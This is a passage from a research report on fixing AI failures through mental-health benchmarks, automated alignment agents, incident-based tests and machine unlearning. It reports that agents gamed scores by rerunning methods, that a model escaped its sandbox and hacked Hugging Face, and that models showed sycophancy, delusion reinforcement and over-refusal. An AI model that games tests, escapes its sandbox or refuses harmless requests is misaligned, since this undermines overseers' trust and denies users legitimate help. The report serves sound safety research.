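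Long conversations were a particular concern because a model that answers one message well may respond badly after fifty. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that its latest models stayed over 95% reliable in a set of difficult long conversations about self-harm and suicide. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work*, published in February 2026, announced further tests that simulate extended conversations. By October 2026, according to Digital Trends, citing a *Wall Street Journal* report, OpenAI was reporting that newer models followed its safety policies in about 99% of answers in long simulated conversations about self-harm, compared with 86% for an earlier model. OpenAI also claims that GPT-5 reduced sycophancy by more than two thirds compared with its predecessor.

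OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4o from ChatGPT by August 2026, though programmers could still use it through the company's API. Digital Trends counts at least 13 lawsuits over alleged harm from the model, but cautions that the reported links between long conversations and deaths don't establish that the chatbot caused them. Withdrawing a model removes all its failures from a product at once, provided the replacement doesn't share them.

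OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) presents an open test that also covers everyday problems, such as a difficult relationship. It contains 1,215 invented conversations, just over half of them not urgent, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI pone a prueba las respuestas de la IA sobre salud mental*. For each conversation, two specialists independently wrote criteria for a good answer and a third reviewed them. Each helpful or harmful feature of an answer earns between −10 and 10 points. The models still had trouble asking for the right context and judging how urgent a situation was. OpenAI designed the test, chose one of its own models as the grader and published the scores, so Diario TI advises against treating the results as independent clinical validation.

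Outside tests support part of the company's account. Transluce, a nonprofit AI lab, simulated more than 50,000 conversations with 77 versions of models from several companies. The newest models reinforced delusions or mania in about 2% to 36% of conversations, compared with 69% to 82% for GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5. OpenAI and Anthropic gave Transluce anonymised information about real conversations, which helped make the simulated users realistic. The newer models still sometimes helped with creative writing about suicide when details suggested the user was writing about themselves.

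Common Sense Media, a group that reviews technology for families, found that ChatGPT missed more than one in four of the crisis referrals the group considered necessary on teen accounts, according to Business Today's *ChatGPT for teens may not be as safe as parents think*. A company can score 99% on tests that use its own definitions and still fail when an outside group applies different ones.

### Automated researchers

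Much of the delay in correcting a known failure comes from researchers having to propose a method, run it, and check that it generalises without damaging the model. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026), a study from Anthropic's fellows programme, tested whether AI agents could do this work instead. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026), from the same programme, introduced an earlier agent that also reduced failures such as sycophancy and political bias by training models further.

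The 2026 agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and worked on ten failures, including deception, hallucination, sycophancy and privacy violations. Each failure had its own target, an open model with 2 to 7 billion parameters that still showed the failure clearly. Five agents worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours, sharing their code and results. In each attempt, an agent could train the target for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor.

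The agents had to create their own training data from a description of the failure, not from recorded bad outputs. Their instructions defined the failure, named three to five public benchmarks and gave the target's starting score on each. The agents never saw the benchmark questions, and a monitoring model rejected any method that used benchmark data or copied answers from a stronger model.

For each benchmark $b$, the researchers measured how much of the distance to a perfect score of 1 the trained model had covered:

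$$\text{closed}_b = \frac{\text{score}_b - \text{baseline}_b}{1 - \text{baseline}_b}.$$

The researchers combined the results with a geometric mean, which penalises uneven progress. If a method closes 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and 10% on a third, the geometric mean is 40%, compared with an ordinary average of 57%. If it makes no progress on just one benchmark, the combined score is zero. Requiring progress on every benchmark mattered because the results did not generalise when agents optimised a single one. A developer working from user reports should probably also build several different tests of the same failure before trying to fix it.

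According to Anthropic's summary, the best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. They also improved results on a benchmark unknown to the agents and worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. Model use cost about $4 an hour per agent, so running five agents for the full 48 hours would cost about $960, plus the computing for training and testing.

Most of the agents settled on techniques already popular in the literature. For sycophancy, 98% of the methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. In one agent's version, a frozen copy of the original model answers a question without any pressure from the user, and the model in training learns to answer the same way when the pressure is added. For power-seeking, 95% of methods used preference training, mostly DPO. For jailbreaks, the agents combined training on safe answers with edits to the internal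 activity linked to refusal.

Chen and colleagues found that 74% of all the methods used text that the target model had generated itself. This is more evidence that good answers need not be hard to obtain, since even small models could generate their own once the agents had set up the right conditions. This approach works only if the model can already behave well in some circumstances. If a model hasn't learned a fact, removing the pressure won't produce a correct answer to train it on.

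The researchers also collected 30 ideas from 28 people with experience in AI safety. The best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven failures the people addressed. On deception, six people's methods closed 20% of the gap on average, while the best of the agents' roughly 150 scored methods closed 85%. The comparison favored the agents because the people could not revise their ideas after seeing results, and because selecting the best of so many scores raised the agents' figure somewhat by luck.

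#### Side effects

To measure side effects, the researchers tested every trained model on 300 general-knowledge questions, 200 mathematics problems and 200 prompts with precise instructions. They rejected a method only if a model's 95% confidence interval on one of these tests lay entirely below the original model's.

That rule allows considerable damage because, with so few questions, a score had to fall by roughly 11 to 13 points before a method failed. Instruction-following scores fell for all ten chosen methods, and they fell by 9.5 to 12 points for the methods against five failures, including hallucination and privacy violations. The mathematics score fell by 10 points for the method against reward hacking. Anthropic's summary says that the fixes worked "without degrading capabilities", but Chen and colleagues more carefully describe the check as ruling out a collapse. For a company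 with millions of users, a model that ignores one more instruction in ten would lead to many new complaints.

The main check also did not measure whether the models refused more harmless requests. The researchers added that test for larger models and for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which had not yet had most of Anthropic's usual alignment training. In the Opus 4.8 experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to correct all ten failures at once, and the researchers rejected any method that made one of them significantly worse. After about 60 hours, the best method had closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the released version of Opus 4.8. That method used only about 2,400 examples, made from simple templates and public datasets.

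That number is impressive, but the final comparison used Petri, the same auditing tool the agent had been optimising its score on. In the experiments with small models, the researchers had reserved Petri as an independent test. The released model had also been trained for many purposes that this score doesn't measure.

The agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by rerunning the same method in the hope of a luckier score. None of the methods the researchers reported came from these attempts.

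A more basic limit is that the agents need a benchmark to work against. Chen and colleagues warn that new or rare failures may not have one. User reports and red-team findings are therefore still necessary, though perhaps more as material for new tests than as a forget set. Once someone has noticed a failure, defined it and built a few good tests, agents may be able to do much of the remaining work.

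### Learning from agents' incidents

When an agent does something harmful, the developer usually has a record of its actions. According to The Decoder, an OpenAI model escaped its test environment in July 2026 and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. The record of such an incident is a kind of negative example, with the task as the prompt and the agent's actions as the output. But much of the record may be harmless, as with audit transcripts. The next incident will also probably involve different systems and commands, so suppressing the recorded commands would do little to prevent it.

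A developer can instead recreate the situation that led to the incident. Anthropic did this after cybersecurity incidents involving its own models, because its audits before release had not revealed misalignment that serious. It added tests for the same behaviour, including a capture-the-flag task, a security exercise in which an agent has to find a hidden piece of text. Anthropic deliberately misconfigured the task so that it cannot be solved within the permitted limits. A well-behaved agent should presumably stop or report the fault, while a badly behaved one may look for the text in systems it has no permission to enter.

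Such a test needs only the circumstances of the incident, so it can leave out the names and data of the organisations affected. It can also catch an agent that does the same thing in a different way.

It is less clear how much the incidents have contributed to training. Anthropic found no single root cause, but found that biased reasoning had become less common in its successive production models. It suspects newer training environments are responsible and offers some evidence. Those environments could have improved the models without containing any of the recorded actions.

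### Unlearning in released products

No developer appears to have said publicly that it applies unlearning to user-reported examples in a deployed model. Some may do it, since companies publish few details of their training, but the corrections they have described use other methods. OpenAI replaced its sycophantic update with an older model, and it improved answers to people in distress with written definitions, ideal answers and further training.

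The closest match to unlearning, in the sense of suppressing behaviour, is the reinforcement learning OpenAI describes, which makes low-rated answers less likely. For a short time in 2025, thumbs-downs from users contributed to it directly. But the same training also makes high-rated answers more likely, so it never depended on negative examples alone, and OpenAI doesn't call it unlearning.

The automated researchers could choose unlearning, because the survey of earlier work they consulted covered it alongside preference training and other methods. For the three failures whose winning approaches Chen and colleagues describe most fully, the agents mainly chose methods that gave the model a better behavior to adopt.

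## Checking that the behaviour stays away

Training on a forget set directly targets the examples in it, so a model may stop giving those recorded answers and still give the next user the same bad advice. A program that blocked 500 recorded prompts word for word would pass a test on those prompts but fail as soon as someone changed a word. To find out whether a fix generalises, a developer has to set some examples aside before training and test the model on those.

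The developer needs two kinds of test prompt. Liu and colleagues distinguish in-scope examples, where the behaviour should change, from out-of-scope examples, where it should stay the same. The boundary can be hard to draw because facts imply one another. If a model should stop revealing where a private person lives, a question about that person's nearest railway station is probably in scope, while a question about the town's trains is not.

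### Splitting the examples

Picking test examples at random is the simplest method, but it works badly when the collection contains near-duplicates, because some versions of a failure go into training and others into the test. Merging duplicate reports removes much of this problem, but the problem comes back if the developer generates variants of each failure before splitting the collection.

Suppose a developer has 20 distinct failures, with ten differently worded prompts for each, and sets aside 40 of the 200 prompts for testing. After training, the model avoids the bad answer on 95% of new wordings of a failure it trained on, but on only 10% of prompts about other failures.

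| Split | Training prompts | Test prompts | Test prompts fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 160, covering all 20 failures | 40, from the same failures | 38 (95%) |
| By failure | 160, covering 16 failures | 40, from the other 4 failures | 4 (10%) |

The model generalises equally well in both rows. With the random split, the chance that all nine other versions of a test prompt also land in the test set is about one in five million, so practically every test prompt has a near-copy in the training data.

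The 95% is accurate for users who run into one of the 20 known failures, but it doesn't measure how well the fix handles new ones. If 6% of future reports describe new failures, the fix would handle about 90% of all reports (0.94 × 95% + 0.06 × 10%). A developer needs both test scores to work this out. The 10% is a rough estimate because it is based on only four failures. Running the experiment five times, with a different four failures held out each time, would cover all 20 but would require five training runs.

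Software can help to find near-duplicates before the split. Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, measure how alike two sentences $s_1$ and $s_2$ are by

$$\text{Sim}(s_1, s_2) = 1 - \frac{d(s_1, s_2)}{\max(|s_1|, |s_2|)},$$

where $d$ is the smallest number of single-character changes that turns one into the other and $|s|$ is a sentence's length. "How do I get revenge on my friend?" has 34 characters, and turning "friend" into "boss" takes six changes, so the two questions have a similarity of 0.82. The measure would miss a request for the same advice in quite different words, so the developer should also compare meanings.

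Two nearly identical prompts can also need separate corrections. *FIT to Forget* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of texts that differ only in a person's name. A developer who merged them would leave one person's data in the model. For testing, the developer only needs to keep both on the same side of the split.

The same reasoning applies to other things that examples have in common:

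- **Failure type.** The developer could train on bad advice about revenge and stalking, then test on blackmail. It should decide beforehand how far the fix ought to reach, since training against blackmail can't be expected to correct false dates.
- **Reporter.** People have habits of wording, and a few prolific red teamers can supply most of a collection. Keeping all of one person's reports on the same side tests whether the fix works for someone else.
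- **Time period.** Training on reports up to June and testing on July's imitates real use, in which a fix always meets later questions. The July reports should come from the old model. After the release, people can only report failures that survived the correction, so those reports would make it look worse than it is.
- **Language.** *μ²-Bench* (2026), a test of unlearning in many languages, keeps some languages out of training altogether.

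Keeping all reports from some users and time periods for testing is sensible and standard in machine learning, but there seems to be little evidence on how much it changes unlearning results. Any test set also becomes less reliable with repeated use. A developer who tries thirty versions of a fix and keeps the one with the best score has partly fitted the fix to the test, so some examples should stay unused until the final check.

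### Fixes that are too narrow

Translation is a demanding test of narrow learning because it changes every word of a prompt but keeps the meaning. *Multilingual Amnesia* (2026) reports an experiment in ten languages with TOFU, the benchmark of fictitious authors. The researchers made the model unlearn some of these authors in one language at a time, then measured the probability that it gave the forgotten answers in English.

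| Language of the forget set | Probability of the forgotten answer in English |
|---|---|
| No unlearning | 0.98 |
| English | 0.00 |
| Korean | 0.29 |
| French | 0.32 |
| Russian | 0.45 |
| Hindi | 0.78 |
| Model that never learned about the authors | 0.09 |

If a user reports a failure in Hindi and the developer trains only on the Hindi text, the model may still give much the same answer in English. *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning* (2026) found that whether Llama 3 seemed to have forgotten a fact could depend on the language of the question.

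*Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (2026) reports a more reassuring result. It tested models that had unlearned 1% of the TOFU authors with 280 plainly translated questions in seven languages, and only 2.95% of the tests produced a leak. The two results may be compatible, because this study compared the wording of written answers, and a model can give a forgotten answer a fairly high probability without writing it in a particular reply. There were no leaks in Arabic, Hindi or Japanese, but this is weaker evidence of forgetting if the original model also struggled to answer in those languages. A developer should therefore test the original model on every translated question too.

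### Fixes that go too far

A model trained to avoid bad answers may begin to refuse harmless requests, which researchers call over-refusal. XSTest and OR-Bench measure it with harmless prompts that look dangerous. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) used both to audit 21 open-weight models, many of them from earlier years. In one case, a user wrote that they loved their people and were proud to be Jewish, and Llama 3 declined to respond on the ground that its reply might seem discriminatory. Unlearning hateful answers could easily cause this failure if the forget set mentions Jewish people and the retain set doesn't.

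The table gives some of their results on OR-Bench.

| Model | Harmless prompts refused | Harmful prompts answered unsafely |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.80% | 0.16% |
| Llama 3 8B | 11.12% | 0.30% |
| Falcon 3 7B | 9.47% | 0.00% |
| DeepSeek R1 7B | 0.26% | 29.71% |
| Airavata 7B | 40.70% | 11.70% |

Across all 21 models, the two rates were almost uncorrelated (−0.03). A developer therefore can't infer from frequent refusals that a model is safe, and Qwen's results suggest that safety doesn't require many needless refusals. But this comparison is between different models, and a particular correction to one model may still reduce one kind of error while increasing the other. The two automatic judges in the audit agreed well about refusals and much less about unsafe answers, so the refusal rates in the first column are more reliable than the unsafe-answer rates in the second.

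Newer models refuse few of the older test prompts. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (September 2026) reports a test of six models on 5,914 harmless prompts from over-refusal benchmarks, and describes the classic benchmarks as close to saturated, with little room left for improvement. Anthropic describes the over-refusal rate of its own Claude Opus 5 as among the lowest of any recent model. The September study counted prompts that a provider's classifier blocked separately from those that the model itself refused. A developer should do the same, because retraining the model would not stop a separate classifier from blocking harmless requests.

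Over-refusal rates are much higher in some specialised fields. In *RefusalBench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 refused harmless biology prompts in 91.7% of trials and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 41.7%. The test had only 12 such prompts, with five trials of each. The results would be the same if Opus 4.7 had refused the same eleven prompts every time and Sonnet 4.6 the same five. In that case the effective sample size is 12, and the rate for Opus 4.7 could be anywhere from about 65% to 98%. Even a 65% refusal rate would seriously hinder a biologist. Rates are also high for speech. *AOR-Bench* (2026), which tests models that accept audio, found an average over-refusal rate of 66.2% for Gemini 2.5, and all the models refused less when they also received a written description of the background.

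Anthropic has reported this trade-off in Claude Sonnet 5. In the company's programming tool, the model refused malicious cybersecurity requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more legitimate ones.

Small increases in needless refusals are easy to miss. *Claude Opus 4.5: Model Card, Alignment and Safety*, a commentary on LessWrong, cites Anthropic's figures showing that Opus 4.5 refused 0.23% of harmless requests and Sonnet 4.5 refused 0.05%. A developer who tested each model on 1,000 harmless prompts would expect about two refusals from Opus 4.5 and one or none from Sonnet 4.5, and would have a 10% chance of seeing none from Opus 4.5. Detecting such a difference takes many thousands of prompts, or a smaller set that closely resembles the forget set, where needless refusals are more likely.

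### Fixes that wear off

Companies keep training their models after a correction, to teach new skills or adapt them to a customer. This later training can bring the old behaviour back even if it contains none of the forgotten material. Researchers call the effect benign relearning.

Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024) showed in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?* that further training can bring back several kinds of unlearned content. In one experiment, a model that had unlearned material about *Harry Potter* no longer named Hermione Granger when a question described her. They then trained it on passages about other characters, with every sentence containing her name removed, and it named her again. In tests on *Harry Potter* and TOFU, forgotten names returned more than 70% of the time when the unlearning had been light. They returned less often after more thorough unlearning, and longer retraining did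 not always bring back more. Hu and colleagues concluded that the methods they tested hide knowledge rather than remove it.

Researchers have since disagreed about which training data is most likely to have this effect. The *BLUR* benchmark (2025) found that training on any of its harmless datasets partly reversed unlearning, and that datasets that overlapped more with the forgotten material reversed more of it. Yoon, Hong and colleagues repeated some of these experiments and noticed that the datasets differed in size, so the models had trained for longer on some than on others. When they trained for the same number of steps on each dataset and recorded the strongest recovery at any point, most of the advantage of related topics disappeared. On *Harry Potter*, even meaningless filler text reversed unlearning about as well as text about the characters.

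They proposed that the form of the sentences matters more, and tested this on TOFU with models that had unlearned the full names of certain authors. One group of models then trained on other facts about the same authors, such as their birthplaces. Another trained on questions that asked for the full names of different authors, in nearly the same words as the forgotten questions. The second kind of training restored more of the forgotten names with all three unlearning methods. After 50 steps of gradient ascent, training on facts about the same authors restored no names, while training on the similar questions restored some within a few updates. This is probably because training on similarly worded questions changes the model's parameters in nearly the same direction as training on the forgotten text.

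Paraphrasing the forget set into varied sentence forms before unlearning takes little effort and may help keep the behaviour from returning. When Yoon, Hong and colleagues did this, later training restored much less of what had been unlearned, and the unlearning was faster and did less damage to other abilities. Developers who collect user reports already have some of this variety, unless they generate all their variants from one template.

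Sometimes the behaviour returns only partly. In *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025), models that had unlearned hazardous knowledge recovered some of it after training on ordinary encyclopedia text, but their scores stayed well below the original ones.

To measure return fairly, a developer has to allow for what any model could learn from the new data. *When Forgotten Facts Return* (2026), a study of networks that store facts as a graph rather than of language models, compares the unlearned model with one retrained without the forgotten facts, after both have had the same further training. If $A$ is accuracy on the forgotten facts and $D'$ the new data, the comparison amounts to

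$$\text{return} = A(\text{unlearned, then trained on } D') - A(\text{retrained, then trained on } D').$$

A developer who corrects a model using user reports usually has no retrained model to compare it with, but can still track how much of the improvement survives. If harmful answers fell from 50% to 3% and rose to 20% after the next update, the model lost 17 of the 47 points it had gained, or about 36%. The developer should therefore rerun the held-out tests after every update, including updates unrelated to the failure. Compressing a model to make it cheaper to run can also bring back forgotten content, so the developer should test the version that people will receive.

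### When reports keep arriving

Most unlearning experiments involve only one correction. A company with users gets new reports every week, and each correction starts from a model that earlier corrections have already changed.

Wuerkaixi, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Localization of Knowledge Negation for Continual LLM Unlearning*, describe two ways the damage grows. Each correction slightly reduces the model's general ability, and the losses add up. Earlier corrections also weaken material due for removal later, especially when the requests are similar. In their experiment with five successive requests, the model had already partly forgotten the later ones before it trained on them. The usual amount of training on such a request then changes the model more than necessary, so each later correction does more harm than it would have done on its own.

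Belieni, Erthal and colleagues (2026), in *Preserving Utility in Continual LLM Unlearning via Orthogonal Projections*, measured how much general ability a Llama model with 1 billion parameters lost over five unlearning requests in a row, each covering two fictitious authors and 40 questions. The score for general ability started at 0.599. After the fifth request it was 0.496 with NPO, 0.463 with SimNPO and 0.159 with gradient ascent. Training the model to say that it didn't know the answers did the most damage. The score was still 0.562 after the first request, but it had fallen to 0.040 by the third. The score is a harmonic mean, which drops towards zero if any one part does, and it probably fell this far because the model had started to refuse questions about authors it was supposed to remember.

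Belieni and colleagues warn that a new correction can also undo earlier ones. Their averages over all the requests so far show little sign of this, though an average could hide the return of a single author. Loss of ability was the larger problem.

Xu and colleagues tested a much longer series of 300 requests, using invented personal, copyrighted and harmful texts. The table shows their results for an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which guessing scores about 25%, and GSM8K consists of school maths problems. The last two columns show how closely the model matched a reference model on texts it was meant to keep, where 1 is a perfect match.

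| Method | MMLU after 300 requests | GSM8K after 300 requests | Match on kept texts after 60 | Match on kept texts after 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 66.0 | 58.8 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gradient ascent | 24.4 | 0.0 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| NPO | 58.4 | 50.8 | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| NPO with a KL penalty | 61.2 | 53.0 | 0.68 | 0.60 |
| ALKN (Wuerkaixi and colleagues) | 62.2 | 57.1 | 0.80 | 0.62 |
| FIT (Xu and colleagues) | 65.6 | 57.0 | 0.88 | 0.71 |

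Gradient ascent destroyed the model within 60 requests. FIT barely lowered scores on the two general tests, but its match on the kept texts fell from 0.88 to 0.71. As with SimNPO, general tests show little of the damage to material close to the forget set.

FIT skips text that repeats an earlier request, chooses a gentler or harsher unlearning method for each request, and changes only the quarter of the model's layers that matter most for that request. Removing the choice of method had the largest effect, with the mathematics score falling to 14.1. Removing the filter for repeated text lowered the match on kept texts from 0.71 to 0.63, which gives developers another reason to merge duplicate reports.

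Published results for these methods don't hold reliably in other tests. Wuerkaixi and colleagues report that ALKN kept over 95% of a model's ability, but in tests by Belieni and colleagues it reduced the score from 0.599 to 0.004 after five requests. The models and settings differed, and each of the three groups found that its own method worked best overall.

The method that Belieni and colleagues propose prevents new corrections from changing how the model processes earlier ones. Each layer of a network multiplies its input $x$ by a table of weights $W$. After each request, the method stores a compact summary of the inputs that the forgotten prompts produced. When the next request calls for a change $G$ to the weights, the method applies only

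$$\tilde{G} = G(I - P),$$

where $I$ leaves an input unchanged and $P$ picks out the part of it that lies in the stored summary. For an input that lies wholly within the summary, $Px = x$ and so $\tilde{G}x = 0$, which means that the layer responds exactly as before. With this addition, the final score rose from 0.159 to 0.461 for gradient ascent and from 0.496 to 0.532 for NPO. However, every request leaves less room for later changes, and the researchers tested only five requests on models with up to 3 billion parameters. They did not test whether later training would bring the forgotten answers back.

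A simpler approach is to make fewer corrections. *ICCU* (2026) describes collecting requests and handling them in periodic rounds. *SoK* (2025), a survey, mentions unlearning the whole accumulated set each time instead of adding one correction to another. It reports that a single step often removes well over 3% of a model's ability. At 3% a step, 20 steps would remove about 46%. Starting again from the original model each time avoids this accumulated loss, but the developer must keep every old forget set, including the private details that people asked it to erase.

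### Suppression or erasure

If the aim is safer output, suppression without erasure can be enough. A user who gets good advice is not harmed by the model's ability to give bad advice under other training. A company that runs its own model can also add a filter, retest after each update and correct the model again if the behaviour returns. The retained information may even be useful, since a model with information about which household chemicals react dangerously can warn people not to mix them. Liu and colleagues similarly say that removing the influence of data is often crucial for protecting intellectual property, while removing a capability is more practical for safety.

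Suppression also doesn't have to change the model. Belieni and colleagues describe a system called CURaTE that compares each question with stored requests and refuses those that are similar. The model's parameters stay the same, so corrections don't damage them, however many are added. The weakness is that the system relies on the comparison to catch the right questions. Another system, O³, applies its unlearning only when a detector recognises the question. In Belieni and colleagues' tests with TOFU, O³ preserved the model's ability very well but made it forget little, probably because the detector missed many questions.

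Unlearning private information has to meet a higher standard, because a single failure can do lasting harm. Reducing bad advice from 50% of answers to 3% helps most of the people who ask, but a home address that appears in one answer can be copied and posted anywhere. *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning* argues that a claim to have forgotten something should hold for every route to the information, including paraphrase and translation. A person who asked a company to erase their address may also object to the model retaining it at all, however rarely anyone sees it. Approximate unlearning doesn't settle that objection, and Belieni and colleagues caution that their method is not certified deletion and may not satisfy the law on its own.

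The case against suppression is strongest when a developer publishes a model's weights. Anyone can then run the model without the developer's filters and train it further, and the developer can't recall the copies. Someone who adapts the model to write product descriptions might restore the forgotten content without meaning to. Hu and colleagues point out that a developer can face the same problem without publishing the weights if it lets customers fine-tune the model, though it can still inspect their data and test the result.

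A developer that plans to release weights should first train several copies of the model on different harmless datasets and repeat the held-out tests on each. If the forgotten content returns, the fix isn't ready, and even if it doesn't, some other dataset might still bring it back. Retraining the model from scratch without the material is much more secure for private data, but it costs far more and can't stop someone else from teaching the model the same thing later.
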